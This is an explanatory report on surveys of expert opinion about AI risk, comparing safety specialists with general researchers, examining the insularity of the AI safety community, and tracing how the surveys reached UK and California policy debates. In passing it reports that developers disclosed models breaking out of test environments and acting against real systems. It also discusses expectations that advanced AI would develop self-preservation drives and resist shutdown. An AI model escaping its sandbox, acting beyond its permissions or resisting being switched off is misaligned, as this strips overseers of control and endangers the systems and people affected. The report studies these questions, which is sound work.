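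A third comparison uses almost the same terms for both groups. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports on forecasters it describes as mostly junior AI professionals with views common in the safety community. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. High-level machine intelligence means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 38% of general researchers gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

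But the gap depends on which specialists answer and on the answer format. Clarke and colleagues' respondents gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. That median is no higher than the general researchers' median for losing control of AI, even though their survey's definition of catastrophe was broader. The format may have lowered the estimates, because respondents chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%.

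Specialists also disagreed about how a catastrophe would happen. Clarke and colleagues told respondents to assume that AI had caused one and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other". The median for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, but every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

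Even insiders can overestimate how worried their colleagues are. Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of a drastic loss of future value from unsolved technical safety problems. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) gave a chance above 10% on a similar question.

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that in a survey from 2012–2014, people in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%.

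### How much priority safety research deserves

Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", and 70% of general researchers said more. Their broad definition of safety research included policy research and work on making models easier to interpret, as well as work on existential risk. The most similar result for specialists is from 2023, when they almost unanimously supported having "a significant fraction" of a developer's employees work on safety and alignment. Both results show support for safety work, but the first question was about society's priorities and the second was about companies' staff.

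The groups probably differ more on alignment. After reading a summary of the problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, 54% of general researchers called it very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than those other problems, whereas alignment specialists have chosen to work on it.

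In a newer survey, few general researchers named existential risk as their main worry about AI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses to a survey of AI researchers from June and July 2024, which included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) came up more often. Because the question asked for only one worry, these figures don't show how many researchers care about existential risk at all. The team calls the findings a corrective to the safety field's focus on speculative risks.

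The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues corrects some impressions, but it doesn't contradict the one by Grace and colleagues. O'Donovan and colleagues measured which worry ranked first, while Grace and colleagues measured how likely respondents thought one particular outcome was. A researcher can put a 5% chance on extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

Specialists don't always put technical safety research first either. At the 2026 summit, respondents could name up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked 10th of 14, behind advocacy and policy work.

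### Support for practices and rules

Specialists and general researchers differ most on the pace of AI development. Grace and colleagues asked general researchers which rate of progress over five years "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future". 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Only 5% chose "much slower". In AE Studio's survey, more than 60% of alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing development. The two surveys differed in their questions and recruitment, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

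There is less evidence on specific rules. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, AI researchers also rated government policies for systems that might have experiences. They firmly opposed a policy of never regulating them (a mean rating of -1.17), but were divided over regulating now (-0.09) and over regulating once such systems exist or soon will (-0.10).

Specialists seem more supportive of a role for government than general researchers are. In the thresholds survey, they strongly supported government enforcement powers. But that survey covered dangerous systems, not sentient ones, so the two results don't measure a gap between the groups. General researchers may also support more regulation of AI as a whole. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 1,013 AI experts, like the public, wanted more regulation.

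### Field's survey of why experts disagree

When two groups answer separate surveys, their answers may differ because of the questions rather than the people. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked safety researchers and general machine learning researchers the same questions. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

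Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on common objections that an AI model extracted from 42 interviews with AI experts.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
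| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The safety researchers' averages could all have come from a group of just seven people, so only the largest gaps deserve much weight. The largest gaps are on whether catastrophic risks are overstated and whether people could switch off a misbehaving system. The groups were much closer on whether advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself. Academics and industry staff therefore seem more doubtful that AI would succeed in resisting people than that it might try.

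The groups also differed on whether existing methods could produce AGI. This fits a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who thinks AGI needs an undiscovered method has less reason to worry about it now, whatever they think of the arguments about control. AI has advanced since these surveys, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

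Field concludes that experts hold two distinct worldviews. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to believe that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People who see AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

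The evidence for two worldviews is a set of correlations between answers. These show that certain beliefs go together, but not that experts fall into two camps. The same correlations could appear if opinions varied smoothly and most experts were somewhere in the middle.

Many respondents did not know the safety concepts. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

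People who knew AI safety concepts were more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of -0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (the correlation squared), so Field overstates the link by calling it strong. Part of the link may also come from the few safety researchers surveyed, who knew the concepts and were very concerned.

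### Do the arguments persuade people, or do worried people join?

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, general researchers would become more concerned as they learned more. But familiarity and concern would also be correlated if worry led people to read more about safety.

Selection alone can make specialists much more worried about AI than general researchers, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 researchers are very worried. If 10% of the very worried researchers move into safety work, compared with 0.5% of the other 9,000, the field will have 100 very worried members and 45 others. About 69% of specialists will then be very worried, compared with 10% of the original group.

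Grace and colleagues' preprint seems to offer stronger evidence that people who think more about AI tend to be more concerned about it. Reportedly, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about them. But the paper also gives a median of 5% for this outcome in both groups. If 71% of a group had answered above 10%, its median would be above 10% too, so at least one of these results is wrong. Answers to the separate question on extinction differed less, with medians of 9% and 5%. The team warns that people may think a lot about the subject because they are concerned.

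*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard using an adapted version of Grace and colleagues' main extinction question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among general researchers in the earlier survey. Self-selection is probably one reason for the difference, but the wording had also changed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

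In Clarke and colleagues' survey, 69% of specialists said that since their first year in AI safety or governance, they had lowered their estimate of how likely it was that a single hostile AI system would quickly become able to dominate the world. This is some evidence that people arrived worried and later moderated their views, but it relies on their memories. Clarke and colleagues also point out that respondents may have come to think that other scenarios would happen first.

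To separate learning from selection, researchers could record students' estimates of AI risk before they choose a career, then track them for several years. If selection explains the gap, future specialists will already be more worried at the start. Estimates will instead rise after people study the arguments if the arguments explain it, even among students who began as sceptics. Better still, researchers could randomly assign half of a group of interested students to take a course on AI safety this year and the other half to take it next year, and collect everyone's estimates before the second group starts.

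In a very short experiment of this kind, Field had each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rate the nine statements again. One passage, by Stuart Russell, made the case for worrying about alignment, and another was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance.

This result is weak evidence against the idea that learning the arguments raises concern. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per passage if they were evenly divided, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading for under five minutes is also very different from studying a subject for a year. Both explanations could be true, and current evidence doesn't show how much of the gap each accounts for.

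### Different meanings, employers and funders

Small changes in wording can shift estimates by as much as the difference between specialists and general researchers. Grace and colleagues gave different versions of their extinction question to randomly chosen respondents. One group gave a median 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, while another gave a median 10% chance that human inability to control AI would cause it. The second figure should not be higher, because any extinction caused by uncontrolled AI is also caused by AI advances. The paper also cites an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked.

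Wording can't be the whole explanation, since Field found a large gap even with identical statements. But people may interpret the same statement differently. One of Field's respondents thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", while a safety researcher reading about "catastrophic risks" may think first of a system nobody can control.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers think effective altruist funding may have affected how AI Impacts framed its questions on existential risk. Open Philanthropy paid for Grace and colleagues' survey. Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

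Funding can influence which questions a team asks, but it is less clear how it would change the answers of thousands of researchers. A bigger danger is that people worried about AI are more likely to respond. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups they checked responded at similar rates. O'Donovan and colleagues think the safety field has prioritized speculative risks over more immediate ones. Their choice to ask for one top worry suits that view, much as asking for a probability of extinction suits AI Impacts' concerns.

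Views don't differ consistently by type of employer. In Grace and colleagues' survey, academics and industry researchers both gave a median 5% chance of extinction. In Bensinger's survey, the median for the risk from AI systems not doing what people intended was 70% among MIRI staff and 26% among OpenAI staff. People choose employers who share their views, so the jobs may not have caused this difference.

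Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical than staff at frontier developers that AI could improve itself rapidly enough to cause explosive growth. This is the opposite of what might be expected if commercial interests made company staff play down danger. Staff may know more about the latest systems, but a belief in rapid progress also makes their employers' products look more impressive.

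Self-interest may matter more when a rule would cost companies money. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 25% of industry researchers thought companies should be allowed to train AI on any publicly available data (reported in Tech Brew, 2025). Academics were more likely to want companies to get explicit permission from the original creators.

### Where the groups agree

In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 17% thought safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Twenty of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, although they disagreed about its timing and governance. Malicious use was the most common top worry in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, at 10.6%. Specialists in the Delphi study likewise picked weapons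 and cyberattacks most often as a top worry.

People can disagree widely about the size of a risk and still support the same precaution if its drawbacks are small. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and another at 30%, and both think outside audits would cut that chance by a tenth. The first expects audits to reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points and the second by 3 points. Both will support audits if each considers the drawbacks as bad as an extra 0.2 points of risk.

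A long pause in AI development has much larger downsides than more safety research. Suppose one researcher puts the risk from AI at 5% and another puts it at 30%, and both think a pause would cut it by a fifth. The first expects a reduction of 1 percentage point and the second a reduction of 6. If both consider the downsides as bad as 3 points of added risk, only the second will support a pause. This may be why general researchers and specialists both want more safety research but disagree about slowing AI down.

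## Does the agreement come from a narrow community?

Many of the specialists in these surveys know one another and share funders or employers, and a few linked teams wrote most of the questions. Agreement between the surveys is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. But these ties don't explain all of the agreement, because people from other professions also support testing AI models, monitoring them and preparing for emergencies. These other professionals seem less keen than alignment researchers on slowing development, and they have rarely been asked to rate the narrower practices on the 2023 list.

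### The charge, step by step

Critics suspect that the surveys measure the outlook of one community rather than the independent judgement of experts. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Most respondents belong to a small network of organisations.
2. People in the network teach, fund and hire one another, so they come to share an outlook.
3. That outlook, rather than separate study of each practice, produces their answers.
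4. Equally knowledgeable people outside the network would answer differently.

What matters most is whether outsiders would answer differently, because a narrow sample misleads only if a broader one would give different answers. Nuclear reactor engineers also attend the same conferences and hire each other's students, but few people see that as a reason to doubt them when they agree that a reactor needs a containment building.

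### Who answered the 2023 survey

Of the 51 respondents to the 2023 survey, 33 let Schuett and colleagues publish their names.

| Affiliation | Named respondents |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 11 |
| Oxford, Cambridge or UC Berkeley | 8 |
| Think tanks | 5 |
| None given | 3 |
| Open Philanthropy | 2 |
| Other universities (Harvard, Toronto) | 2 |
| Anthropic | 1 |
| Hugging Face | 1 |
| OpenAI | 0 |

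A third of the named respondents worked at one company, and eight of the ten university researchers came from three universities. Luke Muehlhauser, one of two respondents from Open Philanthropy, led its grantmaking on AI governance. Another respondent, Robert Trager, belonged to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey. This pattern is consistent with what the team admitted, that it probably favoured experts it already knew.

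However, the list leaves out 18 of the 51 respondents. Twenty-five respondents worked at frontier developers, but only 12 of them are named, so about 13 of the 18 unnamed respondents were probably developer employees too. Some may have worked at OpenAI. Google DeepMind's share of the whole sample could be from 22% (11 of 51) to 47% (24 of 51).

The network may have influenced the questions as well as the answers. None of the 50 statements mentions discrimination, privacy or copyright. Respondents themselves proposed that developers disclose where their training data comes from and run programmes to make their workforce more diverse.

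Part of the dispute is about who counts as a specialist. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad definition that includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. By that definition, someone who studies racial bias in hiring software is a safety specialist. They argue that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations often talk about their work. The 2023 team looked for people with a record in AGI safety and governance, which was reasonable for a survey about companies trying to build AGI. But this means the survey found agreement within only one group of the experts who study AI's harms.

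### Do people in the network think alike?

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, argues that groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

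The study opens with an imaginary student who joins a reading group on AI risk, chooses a career under its influence and goes to work for a company that builds language models. The student reads safety papers on the community's forums, and other members go into universities and policy organisations. If all these employers hire from the same reading groups, agreement between companies, academia and civil society is less impressive than it looks.

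Many of these people also depend on the same money. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. Donors with ties to effective altruism also fund much of the training for new alignment researchers. Some researchers live with and date people from the same circle. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is the magazine's main funder, so that funding has not prevented this criticism.

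Funding and friendship could affect which ideas become popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". If he is right, interpretability's high rating in AE Studio's 2024 survey may partly reflect what funders liked. But Hendrycks is an insider himself, so people in the field do criticise one another in public.

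Other critics worry more about industry. A journal issue that Ahmed contributed to, discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, argues that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for anything unflattering. Anonymous surveys should reduce this pressure, and about half of the 2023 respondents worked at developers yet supported outside audits of their employers' models.

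Ahmed and colleagues did not study other communities in depth, so we can't tell from their work whether AI safety is unusually closed. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compared AI safety with AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as bias. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 relevant papers from 12 conferences, then mapped who had written papers together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

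The 83.1% figure for collaborations within a field probably leaves out the 51% of the network's 4,564 authors who had published on both safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations stayed within their own field. These percentages imply about 2.8 collaborations within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every one between the fields. That makes 4.9 out of 5.9 collaborations, or 83.1%, but only if the count excludes everyone who had published on both subjects.

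The remaining authors are still divided by field. If they had chosen co-authors at random, only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one field. But the evidence that a few people connect the two fields is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. So most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, which would happen even without a divide between the fields.

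Co-authorship also isn't the same as opinion. People can write papers in separate groups and still want the same rules.

### Is a close network a problem?

Schuett and colleagues reply that the field was small, so their 92 invitees included many of its leading experts. This makes it less likely that they missed a large body of dissenting specialists, but it doesn't address the possibility that specialists as a group share a mistaken outlook.

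A better reply is that someone who has never searched a model for dangerous abilities will struggle to judge how well such searches work. Transformer adds that the field worked almost alone for close to a decade, which left it with a small pool of people who needed to collaborate closely. Slow publication is another reason to rely on familiar colleagues. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI.

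The argument from immersion is stronger for some practices than for others. AI specialists probably know most about dangerous capability evaluations, but bank auditors know more about internal audit teams, and counterintelligence officers know more about espionage. Many of the 2023 respondents could not judge enterprise risk management, which is routine in other industries.

Specialists also disagree too much for a shared outlook to explain all their answers. In Bensinger's poll, their estimates of the risk from AI ranged from 2% to 96%. But people who disagree this much about the risk may still have learned the same remedies from one another.

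*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) interprets the study by Ahmed and colleagues as a warning about intellectual monoculture and heavy reliance on reputation, and recommends that researchers share their materials so that outsiders can challenge their claims. The 2023 team already published its questionnaire, analysis plan, code and ratings, though not respondents' sectors. Sharing these materials helps outsiders find mistakes in the analysis, but it can't reveal the opinions of people the team didn't invite.

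### When a second survey is not a second opinion

Several surveys have found support for evaluations, audits and incident reporting. This would be strong evidence if separate teams had asked separate groups about separately written lists. In fact, the surveys are linked in several ways:

- **Organisers.** Jonas Schuett co-wrote the 2021 survey on existential risk scenarios and led both the 2023 survey and the thresholds survey. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote the 2023 survey and the 2024 survey on systemic risk. Michael Aird, who helped run Rethink Priorities' survey of governance goals, gave the 2023 team suggestions on its paper.
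- **Respondents.** Robert Trager answered the 2023 survey and later co-wrote the thresholds survey.
- **Questions.** The systemic-risk team cited the 2023 survey as a source for 15 of its 27 measures.
- **Funders.** Open Philanthropy commissioned the survey of governance goals and paid for AI Impacts' survey of general machine learning researchers. Two of its staff answered the 2023 survey.

The four projects reached similar conclusions, but the groups behind them are connected. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, has ties to all four. He answered the 2023 survey, helped draft the Singapore Consensus, and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, whose conference attendees rated the draft list for the systemic-risk survey. According to OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, he also co-chaired the expert group that launched the consultation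 run alongside the thresholds survey. None of this is improper, and organisers naturally turn to prominent researchers.

The same names may recur partly because few people in the field do this kind of research. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that work on AI safety and ethics makes little use of surveys, interviews and other research with human participants. Many researchers are unfamiliar with the methods or think they fit the field poorly, and those who want to use them lack time, money and access to participants.

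These links matter because agreement among connected groups is weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones. Suppose experts endorse 90% of useful practices and 30% of useless ones. They are then three times as likely to endorse a useful practice as a useless one, so an endorsement turns even odds that a practice is useful into odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. Endorsements from three independent groups would raise the odds to 27 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3), or 96%. If the second and third surveys asked the same people the same question, the odds would stay at 3 to 1.

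The real surveys fall in between, because they share some organisers and questions but many respondents were new. Most people in the systemic-risk survey specialised in something other than AI safety. Most invitations to the thresholds survey went to the OECD's network, which includes people from government and business in many countries.

### Asking national security practitioners

The 2026 survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is a better test because most respondents had built their careers in another profession. Among those who had worked in the US government, 47% had served in the Defense Department and 36% in the State Department. The Institute for Security and Technology invited 350 people, and 111 (32%) completed the survey. Respondents could receive $150 for answering more than 70 questions, which the team expected to take 30 to 50 minutes.

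Respondents rated six broad ways of reducing catastrophic risk from AI on a scale from 1 (not effective) to 5 (highly effective). Testing and evaluating models came first, with 74% rating it 4 or 5, followed by technical safeguards with 69%. The chapter's summary gives 79% and 74%, perhaps because it leaves out people who were unsure. Large majorities also gave high ratings to monitoring and reporting, and to emergency preparedness. International coordination came last, with 44% in the summary's figures.

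In their comments, respondents worried that the government could not test AI systems for itself. One complained of its "expertise [and] capability dependence on industry voices". These practitioners therefore wanted checks that don't rely on the developer, as the specialists did, but they often had government testers in mind rather than private auditors.

General machine learning researchers were less united on the pace of development. Asked to weigh speed against safety, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Only 12% wanted to "strongly prioritize" safety. By contrast, most alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey wanted a pause or a dramatic slowdown. The two surveys asked different questions, but the general researchers were much less keen on slowing down, so strong support for it may be specific to the safety community.

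Only 10% of the practitioners wanted developers to prioritise systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind many frontier developers are trying to build.

This group had some ties to the AI safety network. The Future of Life Institute supported this survey and employed Risto Uuk, the lead author of the systemic-risk survey. Two of the four authors came from the Forecasting Research Institute, which has run its own studies of AI risk. The team recruited people through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. Of the respondents, 93% had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue.

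The survey's foreword says the organisers chose a sample size to keep the group from being "overly biased in either direction". A larger sample reduces chance variation but doesn't correct a skewed invitation list.

Recent news may also have influenced the answers, since AI policy was changing quickly while the survey was open. But the survey closed on 15 July 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and acted against real systems, so the high ratings for testing were not a reaction to those disclosures.

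### Which practices have support outside the network?

Testing models before release has the best outside support. The national security practitioners ranked it first, and most of the mixed group in the systemic-risk survey thought risk assessments before deployment would reduce each of the four risks. Incident reporting also has good outside support. It was the most supported measure in the systemic-risk survey, and participants in the thresholds survey agreed that companies should report breaches.

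Third-party audits did well in the systemic-risk survey and came second in the 2025 ranking by civil society organisations. The practitioners rated testing in general, without choosing who should do it. People may also mean different things by "audit". Roytburg and Miller note that safety researchers tend to attack a model to find catastrophic failures, while ethics researchers examine how a system treats different groups. Both could support a law requiring audits but disagree about what the auditors should check.

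In the systemic-risk survey, AI safety experts included staged release in their top-ten lists about twice as often as other experts did. The other experts chose risk assessments before training more often than AI safety experts did, and that gap was wider. A sample drawn only from AI safety would have given a misleading picture of wider expert opinion on at least these two practices.

Some of the 2023 practices have still not been clearly tested with outside respondents. The systemic-risk survey combined chief risk officers, board risk committees and internal audit teams into one measure. The thresholds survey had questions about whether companies should notify their boards, governments and independent public bodies, but none about notifying rivals. The practitioners' six categories were too broad to cover any of these practices separately. Bank risk managers, aviation safety investigators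 and competition lawyers could judge these practices from experience that few AI specialists have.

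## How have the surveys been used in law and policy arguments?

The clearest uses of the surveys in policy arguments are in papers by the people who ran them. A 2023 UK paper on safety processes and the 2025 report of a California working group, both commissioned by governments, cover many of the same practices but don't cite the surveys. In debates on two major California bills, lawmakers and their staff cited evidence that included open letters, a poll of business leaders and the developers' own commitments.

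The surveys can support only part of the case for a law. A person can want companies to adopt a practice without wanting the law to require it, and none of the six main surveys compared a law's benefits with its drawbacks.

### Four uses of the results

Schuett and colleagues hoped their 2023 survey would inform lawmakers in the United States, the EU and the UK. They also wanted it to help the Partnership on AI, which was developing shared safety protocols for large models, and people adapting American and international risk-management standards to general-purpose AI.

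The systemic-risk paper by Uuk and colleagues contains examples of all four ways to use such results.

| Use | Example | What it is meant to show |
|---|---|---|
| List of candidate practices | The team cites the 2023 survey as a source for 15 of its 27 measures | These measures are worth considering |
| Evidence of consensus | It calls the 2023 survey the only study of expert consensus on AI safety practices | Experts agree, though not about specific risks |
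| Evidence of feasibility | It reports that at least 91% of its own respondents thought each measure technically feasible | Companies could carry out the measures |
| Reason for legal duties | It concludes from its own results that regulation should mandate incident reporting and independent oversight | The law should require the measures |

The first use is the safest because a list of practices can be helpful even if only a narrow group rated them, whereas a legal duty needs much stronger support.

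Schuett and colleagues, the thresholds team, were more cautious in their 2025 summary. They wrote that their findings "can serve as evidence in ongoing policy discussions", but that more research was needed.

### Two documents without a citation

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) came out five months after the first survey, just before the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety. It describes many of the practices that specialists had endorsed, including risk assessments before deployment, outside evaluation, incident reporting and preparations to pause development. None of its seven footnotes cites the survey.

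The overlap probably has other causes. Officials collected practices that companies already followed or that researchers had proposed, and the survey team had built its own list largely the same way. Six of the nine processes in the paper also matched commitments that leading companies had made in July 2023.

The survey team's ideas may still have reached the government by other routes. The UK government thanks the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey, as one of the organisations that commented on drafts, discussed research questions or suggested practices. One footnote cites a different paper led by Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the survey. Counting citations would miss such influence, but similar wording alone isn't proof of it.

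The UK paper also includes ideas that had relatively weak support in the survey, such as developers giving governments details of a model before training and again before deployment. Officials might have left these out if they had been choosing practices by popularity, but they were writing a "potential menu" for developers and said they were not mandating any particular combination. They also warned that some items might prove infeasible or undesirable.

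The California working group had a more direct connection to legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom set it up in 2024 after vetoing SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the largest models. The group's final report has 145 references but doesn't cite the 2023 or 2024 survey.

The group's recommendations nevertheless resemble those the 2024 respondents favoured. Its draft called for third-party evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, according to *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a briefing by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee for a legislative hearing. The group argued that outside evaluators are more numerous and diverse than a company's own staff and have fewer commercial ties to the developer. It also pointed to tobacco companies, which had hidden their own research on the harms of smoking.

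A critic can examine reasons like these. For example, the claim that an evaluator is independent is weaker if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave no reasons for their answers, so a critic has nothing similar to examine.

Organisers sometimes make broader claims of influence. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) describes its work in its *Annual Report 2024* as "directly informing policymaking processes" in the UK, Europe and the United States. That may be true of its work as a whole, but it doesn't show that any official relied on a survey.

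### The evidence California's lawmakers used

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis of the bill, begins with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies wrote that the companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and that special corporate structures would not change this. The committee also defended the bill's requirements as "not onerous" because the risk assessments broadly matched official guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

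For the 2025 hearing, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cited a poll by the accounting firm KPMG in support of third-party audits. The poll covered more than 1,800 companies, and 91% of the business leaders in it considered regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical AI use. This is weaker evidence than the specialist surveys could have provided, partly because KPMG sells audits. "Ethical AI use" could also include checking a hiring tool for bias, while the 2023 and 2024 surveys covered outside audits of advanced models before deployment.

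The same briefing quotes a joint statement in which scientists from China and several Western countries recommended mandatory registration of models above a certain capability and compulsory third-party audits. In one respect the statement is better evidence for a law than the 2023 survey is, because its signatories explicitly asked for legal requirements.

People can only sign a joint statement or decline to, while survey respondents could show that they supported audits more strongly than registering large training runs. A list of signatures also doesn't show how many people read the statement and disagreed.

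SB 1047's author, Senator Scott Wiener, later introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. Wiener's office said that the bill "codifies" companies' voluntary commitments "to establish a level playing field". This argument rests on companies' existing promises rather than on expert opinion. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says that the bill follows the working group's efforts to design a policy for frontier models and would implement the group's recommendations.

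To address opponents' concerns, lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, according to the same Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis. Specialists' preferences did not reliably predict which provisions would survive negotiation, since audits had been among the most popular practices in the 2023 survey and the most frequent choice in the 2024 top-ten exercise. Incident reporting and whistleblower protections stayed in the bill in narrower forms.

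### A bill that would have turned expert agreement into a duty

An early version of SB 1047 linked expert opinion to legal obligations. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March 2024 text, explains that developers would have had to follow "covered guidance", which included any best practices that relevant experts at universities or nonprofit organisations generally recognised. Developers who could not rule out dangerous capabilities would have had to implement all such guidance before training a model. A first violation could have brought a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour.

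Under that clause, a lawyer could have presented the 2023 survey as evidence of which practices experts recognised. The committee's summary doesn't specify how many experts would have had to agree. If a simple majority of the survey's respondents had been enough, 49 of its 50 practices could have qualified.

The example of a pause in development shows why this would have been difficult to apply. In the 2023 survey, 47 of the 51 respondents wanted developers to pause if they found "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". A court could reasonably have called that general recognition, but the statement didn't specify which capabilities were dangerous enough, so a developer wouldn't have known when the duty applied.

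A developer's lawyer could have cited the same paper in reply, because Schuett and colleagues wrote in their abstract that best practices "have not yet emerged". They asked what developers should do, not which practices the profession already accepted.

The Assembly committee's summary of the June version of SB 1047 no longer lists this clause. SB 53 later included a weaker version of the idea. Under it, large developers describe how they incorporate official standards and "industry-consensus best practices", which depend on agreement within the industry rather than among academics and nonprofit experts.

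### From "experts agree" to "the law should require it"

Expert agreement doesn't lead to a legal duty on its own. A fuller version of the argument has five premises:

1. Specialists agree that developers should adopt a practice.
2. The practice would reduce risk.
3. Developers won't adopt it widely or carefully enough without a law.
4. Legislators can define the practice clearly, and a regulator can enforce it.
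5. The benefits of the law would outweigh its costs.

The 2023 survey supports the first premise for many practices, at least as worded in general terms and as judged by the specialists the team invited.

The 2024 survey is better evidence for the second, because its respondents rated whether each measure would reduce particular risks. But Uuk and colleagues told them to assume that the law required the measure and that a competent regulator supervised it. The ratings therefore describe how well a measure might work under a competently enforced law. They don't show that a law would achieve more than voluntary adoption, because respondents never compared the two.

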